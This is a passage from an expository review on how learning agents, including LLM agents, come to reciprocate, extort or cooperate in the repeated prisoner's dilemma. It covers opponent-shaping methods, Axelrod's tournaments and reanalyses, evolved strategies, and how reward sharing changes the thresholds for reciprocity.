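As p approaches 1/2, the agent's payoff approaches 1.5 and the opponent's approaches 0, which is what the opponent would get by defecting. This is extortion, because the agent makes cooperation the opponent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. It is also conditional cooperation, since the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

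M-FOS learned to do something similar. Against an independent learner, it averaged 1.49 in the units of the running example, compared with 0.70 for LOLA. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. Against LOLA, it earned 1.27. But two M-FOS agents trained with each other earned 0.99 each, almost the full value of mutual cooperation.

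### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explained in three steps how agents that learn extortion can end up cooperating. They studied policies with one round of memory in a game with the same payoffs as the running example, and they used exact gradients.

1. A learning-aware agent, meaning one that takes its opponent's learning into account, learns to extort independent learners. It does so even if it starts by always defecting, since an opponent that is still learning can be led into cooperation.
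2. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each one's policy makes cooperation the more profitable choice for the other. Both become more cooperative.
3. If a population contains both independent and learning-aware agents, both pressures act on the learning-aware agents throughout training. Matches against independent learners keep them from settling into defection, and matches against each other turn extortion into cooperation.

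The reciprocity threshold illustrates the second step. Suppose two players start at (0.7, 0) and learn independently. Each has a reciprocity of 0.7, above the threshold of 1/2, so both gain by cooperating more. If they adjust p and q directly in tiny steps, they follow the circle around tit-for-tat described earlier and arrive at (1, 0.3), where they cooperate fully and still punish 70 per cent of defections.

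Harsher extortion leaves less room for this. A pair starting at (0.55, 0) would stop almost immediately, at about (0.55, 0.05). At that point its reciprocity has fallen to the threshold, and each player cooperates in only about a tenth of the rounds. Meulemans and colleagues' agents kept taking each other's learning into account, so this calculation captures only part of what shaped their behavior.

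Populations of only learning-aware agents ended up in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that these agents can't observe others learning within the period over which they plan, so they get no evidence that tit-for-tat or similar play would make others more cooperative. In the mixed population, always defecting is no longer an equilibrium, because a learning-aware agent can earn more by influencing what the independent learners learn. Learning-aware agents therefore cooperate with each other only when the population also includes independent learners.

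This account also explains LOLA's success. LOLA models its opponent as an independent learner that starts from the real opponent's current policy. If it models only a few learning steps, the modeled opponent still behaves much like the real one, which is another LOLA agent, so LOLA gets both kinds of pressure. With many steps, the modeled opponent's behavior moves far from the real one's, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they modeled few steps and earned little when they modeled many. A policy trained with 20 steps wasn't simply defecting, because a new independent learner trained against it learned to cooperate on unfair terms.

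To extend these results to neural networks, they had to account for learners updating on batches of matches. One move in one match has only a small effect on the opponent's next update, but that update changes the opponent's behaviour in every later match. Their learning rule therefore credits each move with the later rewards from the whole batch. Networks trained with it extorted independent learners and, in mixed populations, cooperated with each other. The M-FOS rule led to defection in the same setting, which they attribute to how it weights the current match relative to later ones.

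### Opponents that an agent must work out for itself

Meulemans and colleagues still had to supply two kinds of agent, one that learns quickly and one that observes this learning and adapts slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a single kind of agent can fill both roles. It adapts to its opponent within each match, using its memory of earlier rounds, while its network's weights change more slowly over many matches.

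The payoffs were again those of the running example, and each match lasted 100 rounds. The agents were recurrent neural networks that took in the whole history of the match. Each agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent that remembered only the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew the fixed opponent's five cooperation probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they were facing.

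Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, which they applied to independent learners. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the moves, observations and rewards of a match. Before choosing a move, a PPI agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then gives more weight to the move with the better simulated results. New matches add to the network's training data. With both methods, agents in the mixed pool converged to mutual cooperation across ten random seeds.

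Two changes to the training made this cooperation disappear:

- **No pool of fixed opponents.** Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection.
- **Identified opponents.** Agents that received a fixed opponent's cooperation probabilities at the start of the match, or a marker showing that the opponent was another learner, also ended in mutual defection.

For PPI, removing the pool also changed the data its network trained on before its first match, from games between random conditional players to purely random moves, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the pool's effect. However, the A2C agents had no such preliminary training, and they also defected without the pool.

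The agents that were told which opponent they faced met the same pool, so their result shows that variety alone was not enough. An agent with this information can learn separate rules for fixed opponents and for learners. It can play the best reply to each fixed opponent from the start, and its rule for learners can develop toward defection, as in ordinary self-play. An agent without this information has to infer from its opponent's moves whether cooperating will increase its reward. It also responds to a learner's moves in this way, which gives the learner an incentive to do something other than defect.

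Weis and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation separately. They first trained a PPI agent only against the random fixed opponents. Within a single match, it worked out the best reply to its opponent and switched to it. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion and earned about 0.9 per round, more than the frozen agent. In the A2C version, the extortioner earned about 1.25.

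Finally, two PPI extortioners trained against each other. Each got the other to cooperate more during a match, and further training reinforced the change. The A2C extortioners also moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C evidence is therefore weaker for this step than for the mixed pool as a whole.

These agents do learn to cooperate conditionally. During training in the mixed pool, they cooperated increasingly with each other but often defected against fixed opponents that did not behave like tit-for-tat. They may not be playing tit-for-tat themselves, because a network with a record of up to 99 earlier rounds can respond to more than the last move.

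### Language models trained in repeated dilemmas

Language models show the same difference between independent learning and opponent shaping. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of Gemma models, each with about 2 billion parameters, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both models learned independently, each ended up with 1.00, the payoff for mutual defection.

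They then replaced one of the two models with a shaper, using a method based on M-FOS. The models played five consecutive matches of 20 rounds each. The opponent updated after each match, while the shaper updated only after all five, to maximise its reward over the whole series. The shaper could track the opponent's learning only through its prompt, which contained the last round's moves and the number of times each combination of moves had occurred so far.

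After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, although the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that no extortion or tit-for-tat strategy could earn as much as the shaper did. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The opponent probably failed to recover because it explored too little. A model that has almost stopped defecting gets little evidence that defecting would earn it more.

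Shaping can also benefit the opponent. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, every run ended in mutual cooperation. The opponent, whose payoffs were unchanged, now averaged 2.86.

Piche and colleagues aimed for agents that would cooperate without being exploitable. LOLA was impractical for this because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. They used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which changes only the credit that each move receives. An advantage, A, measures how much better things went after a move than they usually do. In place of its own advantage alone, agent 1's move in round t receives the credit

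Aₜ¹ + βγ Aₜ² Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ¹,

where the sum covers the earlier rounds k, Aₜ² is the opponent's advantage, and β sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds have gone well for agent 1, the sum is positive and moves that help the opponent gain credit. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative and moves that hurt the opponent gain credit.

With this term, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to play much like tit-for-tat. It cooperated with copies of itself and with an opponent that always cooperated, and it lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar play in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not produce robust cooperation in two games where the players divide items.

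The trained agents were less even-handed in those bargaining games. In the game without messages, they earned 134 per round against unconditional cooperators, who earned about 103. But they were still hard to exploit. When Piche and colleagues froze agents trained for the coin-splitting game with messages and trained new independent learners against them, the new learners learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of learner had come to exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

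Training wasn't always stable. In both bargaining games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. The method also needs the other agent's advantages during training, so agents whose owners keep their rewards private couldn't use it in its current form.

### How much of the result is built in

A sceptic could object that these methods supply the reciprocity that agents are supposed to discover. LOLA's extra term gives the agent information about how its policy will change the opponent's, which an independent learner lacks. Advantage Alignment comes even closer to building in reciprocity, because it adds credit for helping the opponent after good rounds and hurting it after bad ones. Zhao and colleagues say they designed proximal LOLA to learn reciprocity more reliably.

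The objection is only partly right. None of these agents receives a reward for cooperating or for copying its opponent. LOLA's rule can also learn the equilibrium of matching pennies, a purely competitive game where each player should choose heads or tails at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, it produces extortion when it looks many steps ahead. Even the term in Advantage Alignment that looks like reciprocity can be derived from self-interest, assuming the opponent tends to choose the moves it values most. But these methods do build in the knowledge that the opponent is learning and can be influenced. Their success shows that reciprocity can benefit an agent with that knowledge, but not that an independent learner would discover it.

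The 2026 experiment by Weis and colleagues goes further toward answering the objection. Its A2C agents had no model of the opponent's learning and no special credit for helping or hurting the opponent. The pool of fixed opponents did not favour reciprocity either, because Weis and colleagues drew all five probabilities from the same distribution. Opponents that cooperate more after a defection were therefore as common as opponents that cooperate more after cooperation. The agents learned to cooperate conditionally because the pool gave them a reason to find out how an opponent responds.

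But Weis and colleagues chose an environment that made cooperation likely. Half of all matches were against opponents that never learn, the agents weren't told which opponent they faced, and 100 rounds gave them plenty of time to adapt. The researchers also tuned A2C's settings separately for each experiment. Cooperation disappeared when they removed either the fixed opponents or the need to identify them, so two independent learners still don't find reciprocity.

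Weis and colleagues argue that large language models are well suited to learning cooperation this way because they already adapt to what they read and have trained on many kinds of behaviour. The experiment by Piche and colleagues suggests that those advantages aren't enough. Without Advantage Alignment's added term, their models learned independently. They played about half of their games against earlier versions of themselves, the same share that Weis and colleagues gave to fixed opponents, but still learned to defect. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Earlier versions of a model that is learning to defect vary much less than random players do, and ten-round matches leave little time to work out what an opponent will do.

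## What tournament scoring rewards

A tournament can change what an agent learns by exposing it to many opponents and by changing the quantity it tries to maximise. Varied opponents can favour reciprocity, as the mixed pools in earlier examples did, but competitive scoring tends to work against it. When an agent is rewarded for finishing ahead of its rivals rather than for its total points, an opponent's gains count against it.

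### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for playing it, and he received 14. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Garrido-Merchán's example, so two programs that always cooperated with each other would each score 600 in their match, and two that always defected would each score 200. Axelrod told entrants to maximise their total points over all matches, and he ranked the programs by that total.

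Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points per match, and the runner-up averaged 500. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the full table of scores. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect, at least until the last two rounds. The lowest-scoring of these eight averaged 472, and the best of the others averaged 401.

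Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs. Entrants had received a detailed analysis of the first tournament, and they no longer knew how long a match would last.

### Coming first without winning a match

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so its opponent has always defected either the same number of times or once more. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat either ties or loses by 5 points.

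Tit-for-tat won the tournament because a high-scoring draw earned more points than a low-scoring victory. Joss, another entry, copied its opponent's last move but replaced about a tenth of its cooperative moves with defections. Joss beat tit-for-tat 230 to 225, while many other pairs drew 600–600. Tit-for-tat scored at least 595 in ten of its 15 matches, including the one against its own copy. No other program did so in more than nine matches.

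When an agent's reward is its total score across a tournament, it has the same incentive as in a match between two agents that each maximise their own reward. Adding opponents leaves the reciprocity threshold at c/b in each match, and the opponent's points don't enter the calculation.

### Rewarding the lead over rivals

Suppose instead that an agent's reward is its own total minus the average total of its N − 1 rivals. Wolfe and Plotkin did not study this scoring, but we can work out its effect from their formula for how a reactive opponent responds.

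As before, let x₁ be the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates in a long match, and x₂ the opponent's share. The agent earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round and the opponent earns bx₁ − cx₂. The opponent is one of N − 1 rivals, so its score counts against the agent with a weight of 1/(N − 1). Holding all other matches fixed, the match contributes

(bx₂ − cx₁) − (bx₁ − cx₂)/(N − 1)

to the agent's reward. An extra act of cooperation now has two costs. The agent pays c, and it also gives b to a rival, which lowers its relative score by b/(N − 1). When the opponent cooperates in return, the agent gains b, and it gains a further c/(N − 1) because cooperating costs the opponent c.

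The opponent returns a fraction r of the agent's extra cooperation, where r is its degree of reciprocity. Cooperation therefore pays when r times the gain exceeds the cost:

r > (c(N − 1) + b) / (b(N − 1) + c).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold falls as the field grows:

| Players in the tournament (N) | Reciprocity threshold | Share of all (p, q) strategies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
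| 3 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 6.6% |
| 15 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 63 | 0.51 | 12% |
| Very many | approaches 0.5 | approaches 12.5% |

With two players, any gain in one agent's relative score is a loss in the other's, so cooperation can't raise an agent's relative score. Even tit-for-tat, with r = 1, only reaches the threshold. In a ten-round match against tit-for-tat, always cooperating ends in a 10–10 draw, while always defecting wins by 2 to −1.

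Adding a third player reverses this. The opponent's points then count only half as much, so the match against tit-for-tat adds 10 − 5 = 5 to the agent's reward if it cooperates throughout and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 if it defects throughout. But tit-for-tat is an unusually strong reciprocator. Against a player at (0.9, 0.1), whose r is 0.8, cooperation and defection do equally well in a three-player tournament, whereas cooperation would be clearly better under individual reward.

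Relative scoring therefore makes reciprocity harder to learn, especially in small tournaments. New learners usually start with r close to 0, well below c/b, and relative scoring raises the threshold further. A large tournament removes most of this extra difficulty, but learners must still reach the original threshold of c/b.

Including the agent's own score in the average doesn't change its incentives, because it only multiplies the agent's reward by (N − 1)/N, which leaves every comparison between strategies unchanged. Relative scoring matters because the agent's moves affect its rivals' totals. Subtracting a number the agent can't influence would not change its incentives.

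### Rank and match wins

Many tournaments reward only the final ranking. Suppose an agent's prize depends on finishing above one rival. In its match against that rival, the agent is in the same position as in a two-player tournament, where the threshold is 1. In its other matches, the threshold is c/b because those opponents' scores don't affect its prize. An agent that knows the standings would therefore do best to cooperate with strong reciprocators, except its closest rival.

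If the agent can't tell which rival will matter, and each is equally likely to, averaging over the rivals gives the thresholds in the table. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because a prize for first place also makes risky play more attractive.

Rank scoring can also reward sacrifice when one entrant controls several programs. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 tournament in which a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs. The programs could recognise each other and colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places.

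Counting match wins gives a still stronger incentive to defect. It turns each match into a separate two-player contest, so a larger field doesn't weaken the incentive to hold the opponent back. In Axelrod's first tournament, for example, two of the nice programs, one by Tideman and Chieruzzi and the other by Stein and Rapoport, defected in the last two rounds. Against tit-for-tat, those rounds earned them 5 points and then 1, the same total as two more rounds of mutual cooperation. Defecting therefore didn't raise their scores, but it let them win the match 600–595 instead of tying 600–600.

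Rapoport and colleagues reranked the programs in the first tournament by matches won. The new ranking barely correlated with the original (−0.10), and tit-for-tat fell from first place to last. By the scores in their table, Joss won the most matches, 12 out of 14, although it had come twelfth on points. (In the text, they credit the 12 wins to Feld, the program listed just above it.) Among the 223 programs in the 2004 tournament, those that won more matches tended to score fewer total points (a correlation of −0.45).

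### How far the result depended on the design

Tit-for-tat's first victory also depended on which other programs took part. Axelrod noted that two of the lower-ranked entries, Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the ranking of the eight nice programs, and he called them kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 601 against Downing but only 310 against Graaskamp, and the other six nice programs scored between 158 and 433 against the two.

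Without the kingmakers' matches, tit-for-tat falls from first to last among the nice programs, averaging 490 points while the others average 504 to 515. Its main weakness was failing to exploit opponents that didn't retaliate. Against the random program it scored 441, while two other nice programs scored 598, close to the 600 that constant defection would earn on average.

Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, had the group winners play a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42.1 per cent of these tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0 per cent of them. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0 per cent and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8 per cent.

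This shows that tit-for-tat's first place was fragile, but not that the program played badly. The finalists were usually nice programs, which scored almost the same against each other. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs, Stein and Rapoport's won and tit-for-tat tied for last, but their average scores differed by only about one point in 600. The difference came from defecting in the last two rounds, which was possible only because the programs knew how long the match would last.

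They also argue that the payoffs matter, and suggest that tit-for-tat might lose if a lone defector gained 200 and the cooperator lost 200. They didn't run this tournament, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

The second tournament provides stronger evidence for tit-for-tat. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original Fortran programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. The runs differed only in the programs' random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program normally played much like tit-for-tat, but it could escape from cycles of retaliation, and it switched to defecting against opponents that seemed random or very uncooperative.

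The field suited tit-for-tat well. On average, the programs in it cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds. Knight and colleagues point out that entrants already knew tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate well with similar rules. In terms of the reciprocity threshold, the field contained many opponents with which cooperating scored better than defecting.

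Tit-for-tat also usually stayed in first place while the original entries were in the majority. When Knight and colleagues added one newer strategy at a time, averaging each result over 250 repetitions, tit-for-tat won 177 of 209 tournaments. With four newcomers, it won 75 per cent. But in a tournament of 272 strategies, the highest-placed original entry was Borufsen's, which came 16th, and most of the strategies above it were ones that researchers had trained by computer search. Even among the original entries, Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit-for-tat when 1 per cent of moves were random errors.

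### What winning strategies share

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. To avoid depending on a single field of opponents, it repeatedly drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a library of 195. The strategies in each draw played four kinds of tournament: a standard one with a fixed number of rounds, one with random errors, one in which matches could end after any round, and one with both random errors and uncertain endings. This produced 45,600 tournaments, all of which used Axelrod's payoffs and ranked strategies by average score.

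No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. In Glynatsi and Knight's earlier analysis of the standard tournaments, tit-for-tat had a median normalised rank of 0.34, where 0 is first and 1 is last, so about a third of its rivals finished ahead of it in a typical tournament. The leading strategy had a median of 0.007.

From the winners' behaviour, Glynatsi and colleagues drew five recommendations:

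- Don't defect first, unless matches are short or errors are common.
- Retaliate readily in short matches, and forgive more when there are errors.
- Be a little envious, which in practice means taking advantage of opponents that allow it.
- Be clever. Axelrod had warned against complicated schemes, but complex strategies often won.
- Adapt to the other players, so as to cooperate about as often as they do on average.

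The evidence that tournaments reward conditional play is fairly strong. In standard tournaments, strategies tended to rank better the more often they cooperated after mutual cooperation (correlation with normalised rank −0.50, where lower rank is better) and worse the more often they cooperated after mutual defection (0.41).

The case for forgiveness is weaker. Many winners cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them, but in standard tournaments another group of winners almost never did. Across all entrants, strategies that cooperated more after being exploited tended to rank worse in all four kinds of tournament. Forgiveness may help strategies that are good at spotting exploiters and hurt those that aren't, but a comparison across all strategies can't show this.

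Matching the average rate of cooperation is also hard to use as advice. A player could match it by cooperating at random, and any defector could exploit that player. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that tit-for-tat did well historically because copying its opponents keeps its cooperation rate close to the average while limiting its losses. But tit-for-tat didn't finish near the top of their own tournaments, so a strategy needs more than this to do well against a varied field.

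### Strategies trained to win

Ten of the 15 best strategies in those standard tournaments came from an experiment reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies to earn a high average payoff against more than 170 opponents, including most of the classic rules.

The most successful strategy was a lookup table that chose a move from the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two. The table has 64 entries, one for each possible combination of those six moves. Other strategies were small neural networks or finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of internal states as the match proceeds.

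For most of these, Harper and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with 40 candidate strategies.
2. Let each candidate play all the training opponents many times, and record its average score.
3. Keep the 10 best candidates.
4. Fill the other 30 places with new candidates, made by combining and randomly altering existing ones.
5. Repeat this for 500 generations.

For tables that contained probabilities instead of fixed moves, Harper and colleagues used a particle swarm. Its candidates move through the space of possible settings, drawn toward the best settings that they and the rest of the swarm have found. Harper and colleagues call both methods reinforcement learning. Both compare only the scores of whole strategies, whereas policy gradients and Q-learning work out which moves within a match led to a high score.

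Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. The top 11 strategies by median score were all strategies they had trained to maximise payoff. The best averaged 2.955 points per round, just below the 3 points that each player earns from constant mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat never won the tournament.

The trained strategies resembled tit-for-tat in some ways. The leading ones never defected first, cooperated steadily with other strong strategies and quickly learned to retaliate against weaker ones. But they exploited opponents that defected and then didn't punish them for defecting in return. Tit-for-tat can't do this for long, because it cooperates again as soon as its opponent does.

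The simplest trained strategies make the difference easy to see, because they remember only one round:

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained, fixed moves only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |

With fixed moves, the search found grim trigger. With probabilities, it found a more forgiving variant that cooperates about half the time after being exploited. Both differ from tit-for-tat most clearly after DC, when they have just defected against a cooperator, because they keep defecting where tit-for-tat would cooperate. If an opponent defects once and then always cooperates, tit-for-tat retaliates once and returns to mutual cooperation, while grim trigger defects for the rest of the match and earns 5 per round.

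This search therefore found conditional cooperation, including in the fixed-move version, whose table could have represented tit-for-tat. The search produced a different conditional rule because enough opponents in the pool failed to punish exploitation. A pool with more players that were forgiving but alert to exploitation might have produced another rule, and Harper and colleagues say that the best settings depend on the pool.

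The ranking changed when 5 per cent of moves were mistakes. A strategy that another team had designed to distinguish accidental from deliberate defections won, and two that Harper and colleagues had trained in games with mistakes came second and third.

### The same opponents, a different reward

In the error-free tournament, none of the top scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most match wins. Always-defect and one similar strategy each won about 162 of their 175 matches, while the top 11 scorers typically won between 34 and 57. Several extortionate strategies also won many matches without being among the top scorers.

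This fits the threshold calculation. In a field of 176, rewarding a strategy for its lead over the average rival would raise the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.504 in the running example, so it would hardly change what the strategy should do. Rewarding match wins keeps the threshold at 1 in every match, and always-defect never loses a match.

Harper and colleagues' software could also train strategies to maximize the difference between their own payoff and their opponent's. They didn't use this option but suggest it might produce strategies closer to extortion. By the two-player calculation, cooperating could never increase this difference against a reactive opponent, however strongly the opponent reciprocated. Training with this objective could therefore easily lead to plain defection.

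Strategies can also be trained to compete in a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in which players reproduce in proportion to their scores and each new copy replaces a random member of a fixed-size population. A strategy succeeds by taking over the whole population, so its rivals' scores matter as well as its own. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that some strategies trained for this goal developed handshakes, opening sequences of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise each other.

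Strategies that used a handshake were best at keeping invaders out of an established population, but the best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff. Two of the handshaking strategies also rank among the top 15 for match wins in the tournament of 176 strategies. A strategy with a handshake cooperates depending on who the opponent is, rather than rewarding cooperation from any opponent.

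### Why this search doesn't get stuck

When two new learners play each other, neither gains from reciprocating until the other responds to it. Harper and colleagues' candidates avoided this problem because their opponents were finished programs, many of which already rewarded cooperation and punished defection. A candidate that happened to respond to them in the right way scored more in the first generation, without first having to teach its opponents to reciprocate.

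The opponents also stayed the same throughout training, so a high score in one generation was still good evidence in the next. A Q-learner's estimates, by contrast, become outdated when its opponent changes.

Comparing whole strategies also helps. As an earlier example showed, a gradient learner near random play can move away from tit-for-tat even when tit-for-tat would score highest against its opponents. An evolutionary search can make larger changes to its current behaviour, so it can produce a reciprocal strategy by chance, score it over complete matches and keep it. With 40 candidates and 500 generations, the search tested at most 20,000 strategies in each run, out of the 2⁶⁴ ways to fill a 64-entry table.

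The search ranks its candidates against each other, but this doesn't bring back the problem with relative scoring, because the candidates never play each other. A candidate can't lower a rival's score by defecting, so it can improve its rank only by scoring more against the fixed opponents.

However, people had already built reciprocity into those opponents. If the same search ran against a pool of unconditional players, no opponent would reward a candidate for cooperating, and always-defect would earn the highest possible score. If the candidates played only each other, the reward for reciprocating would again depend on how many of them already did so.

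## Sharing reward within a team

A team reward has the opposite effect to a reward for finishing ahead of rivals. Teammates share their rewards, so an agent that helps a teammate gets back part of the benefit. With enough sharing, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its teammate does, so it has no incentive to learn tit-for-tat.

### Equal sharing between two players

Suppose two players pool their payoffs and each receives the joint total. With b = 2 and c = 1, the total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating therefore raises a player's reward by b − c = 1, whatever the other player does. Cooperating would still be the better move if each player received half the total instead.

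Neither player gains anything by checking what its teammate did last. Even if the teammate always defects, cooperating costs the pair 1 and brings it 2. In a long match with a reactive teammate, which cooperates in a share x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁ of the rounds, the joint payoff per round is

(b − c)(x₁ + x₂) = (b − c)[q₂ + (1 + r₂)x₁].

More cooperation raises this total for every r₂ above −1. (At −1, the teammate always does the opposite of the learner's last move, and the total stays the same.) A gradient learner therefore raises both p and q.

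Two identical learners that start at (0.5, 0.5) and take tiny steps move up the same circle around tit-for-tat as before, to about (1, 0.71). From then on they cooperate in every round, so q gets no learning signal. They would still punish 29 per cent of defections, but only because q started low. That is too little to deter a selfish outsider, who would earn 1 per round by always cooperating with one of them but 1.41 by always defecting, while the agent lost 0.71. If occasional mistakes kept the learning signal alive, q would continue to 1, and an outsider could earn the full 2 per round by always defecting.

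### Sharing part of the reward

Now let a learner's reward be 1 − s times its own payoff plus s times its opponent's. Individual reward is s = 0 and equal sharing is s = 1/2. Wolfe and Plotkin studied only selfish learners, but we can extend their threshold to this case. The learner's reward per round is

(1 − s)(bx₂ − cx₁) + s(bx₁ − cx₂).

An extra act of cooperation costs the learner (1 − s)c and gives back sb through the opponent's payoff. When the opponent cooperates in return, the learner gains (1 − s)b but bears sc of the opponent's cost. The opponent returns a fraction r₂ of the learner's extra cooperation, so cooperating pays when

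r₂ > ((1 − s)c − sb) / ((1 − s)b − sc).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is (1 − 3s)/(2 − 3s). The last column of the table shows where two identical learners end up if they start at (0.5, 0.5) and take tiny steps:

| Weight on the other's payoff (s) | Reciprocity threshold | Share of all (p, q) strategies above it | End point of identical learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 12.5% | (0.29, 0), no cooperation |
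| 0.1 | 0.41 | 17% | (0.29, 0), no cooperation |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 26% | (0.29, 0.01), 1% cooperation |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 32% | (0.30, 0.10), 12.5% cooperation |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 41% | (0.34, 0.25), 27% cooperation |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% | (0.50, 0.50), no change |
| 0.5 | −1 | all | (1, 0.71), full cooperation |

Sharing a fifth of the reward doubles the proportion of strategies that make cooperation worthwhile. New learners still start below the threshold, so at first they learn to defect more. Because q falls faster than p, their degree of reciprocity rises as they cooperate less, and at s = 0.25 it reaches the threshold before cooperation has disappeared. Two learners would stay at that point only if they were exact copies. If one is slightly more reciprocal than the other, the difference grows and they move away from it.

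The threshold reaches zero at s = 1/3, or c/(b + c) in general. Above that value, an agent gets more reward by cooperating than by defecting, even with an opponent that never responds to its cooperation.

Modest sharing can preserve the incentive to reciprocate. In an earlier example, a selfish learner learned tit-for-tat when half its opponents played tit-for-tat and half always defected. If the learner shares reward with all of them, cooperating with a defector lowers its reward by 1 − 3s each time instead of 1. At s = 0.2 the loss is 0.4, so the incentive to retaliate is weaker, but a learner that takes small steps still ends at tit-for-tat. Above s = 1/3 the learner gains by cooperating with defectors and ends at always-cooperate.

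Biologists have an equivalent condition for relatives, who have an evolutionary interest in each other's success. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) combines relatedness, written here as k, with responsiveness ρ, a player's tendency to answer the other's behaviour. Cooperation spreads when

b/c > (1 + kρ) / (k + ρ).

If we set k = s/(1 − s) and ρ = r₂, this becomes the sharing threshold. A weight of s = 1/3 corresponds to a relatedness of 1/2, the same as between full siblings. The same formula applies when an agent is scored by its lead over N − 1 rivals, with k = −1/(N − 1).

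*Pathways to social evolution* also cites a model by Marshall and Rowe in which selection for retaliation weakens as relatedness rises. In the paper's own model, a stronger tendency to copy the other player's cooperation offsets that decline.

The calculation assumes two players with the same costs and benefits. In groups whose members differ, sharing can interfere with reciprocity. *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023) found that raising relatedness within an intermediate range made cooperation through reciprocity harder to sustain, and that full cooperation was impossible over a medium-high range. One possible reason is that members with low costs start to cooperate unconditionally, so the others have less to lose by defecting.

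### How much a group has to share

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates the largest share of their own reward that players can keep while cooperation is still the best move whatever the others do. The general formula is b/(b + c), which gives three-quarters in a two-player game with b = 3 and c = 1, and two-thirds in the running example. The two-thirds figure matches the point where the sharing threshold reaches zero.

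Sharing enough reward within a team removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, which tit-for-tat does not do. Sharing also works in a single round, and in a match with a known last round, where the threat of retaliation no longer sustains cooperation.

Larger groups have to share more. Willis and colleagues considered a three-player version in which each cooperator's benefit of 3 goes in equal parts to the other two. Each player can then keep only three-fifths of its reward. With n players who divide the rest equally, the limit is

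b / (b + (n − 1)c).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is one-half for three players, one-quarter for seven and about 6 per cent for thirty. It falls because each player holds a smaller stake in everyone else as the group grows.

Sharing with the right player can help. In another three-player version, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. All three can keep three-quarters of their reward, as in the two-player game, if each gives the remaining quarter to the player whose cooperation benefits it.

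Such an arrangement needs a reward that all players value equally and a way to bind them to the agreement. Agents could also buy stakes in each other's returns. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), independently trained agents that could do so learned more cooperative policies in social dilemmas.

### Cooperators that outsiders can exploit

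Lerer and Peysakhovich used the coin game described earlier to measure how badly team-trained agents do against an outsider. Agents trained on their own points took every coin, while agents trained on the sum of both players' points learned to take only their own colour.

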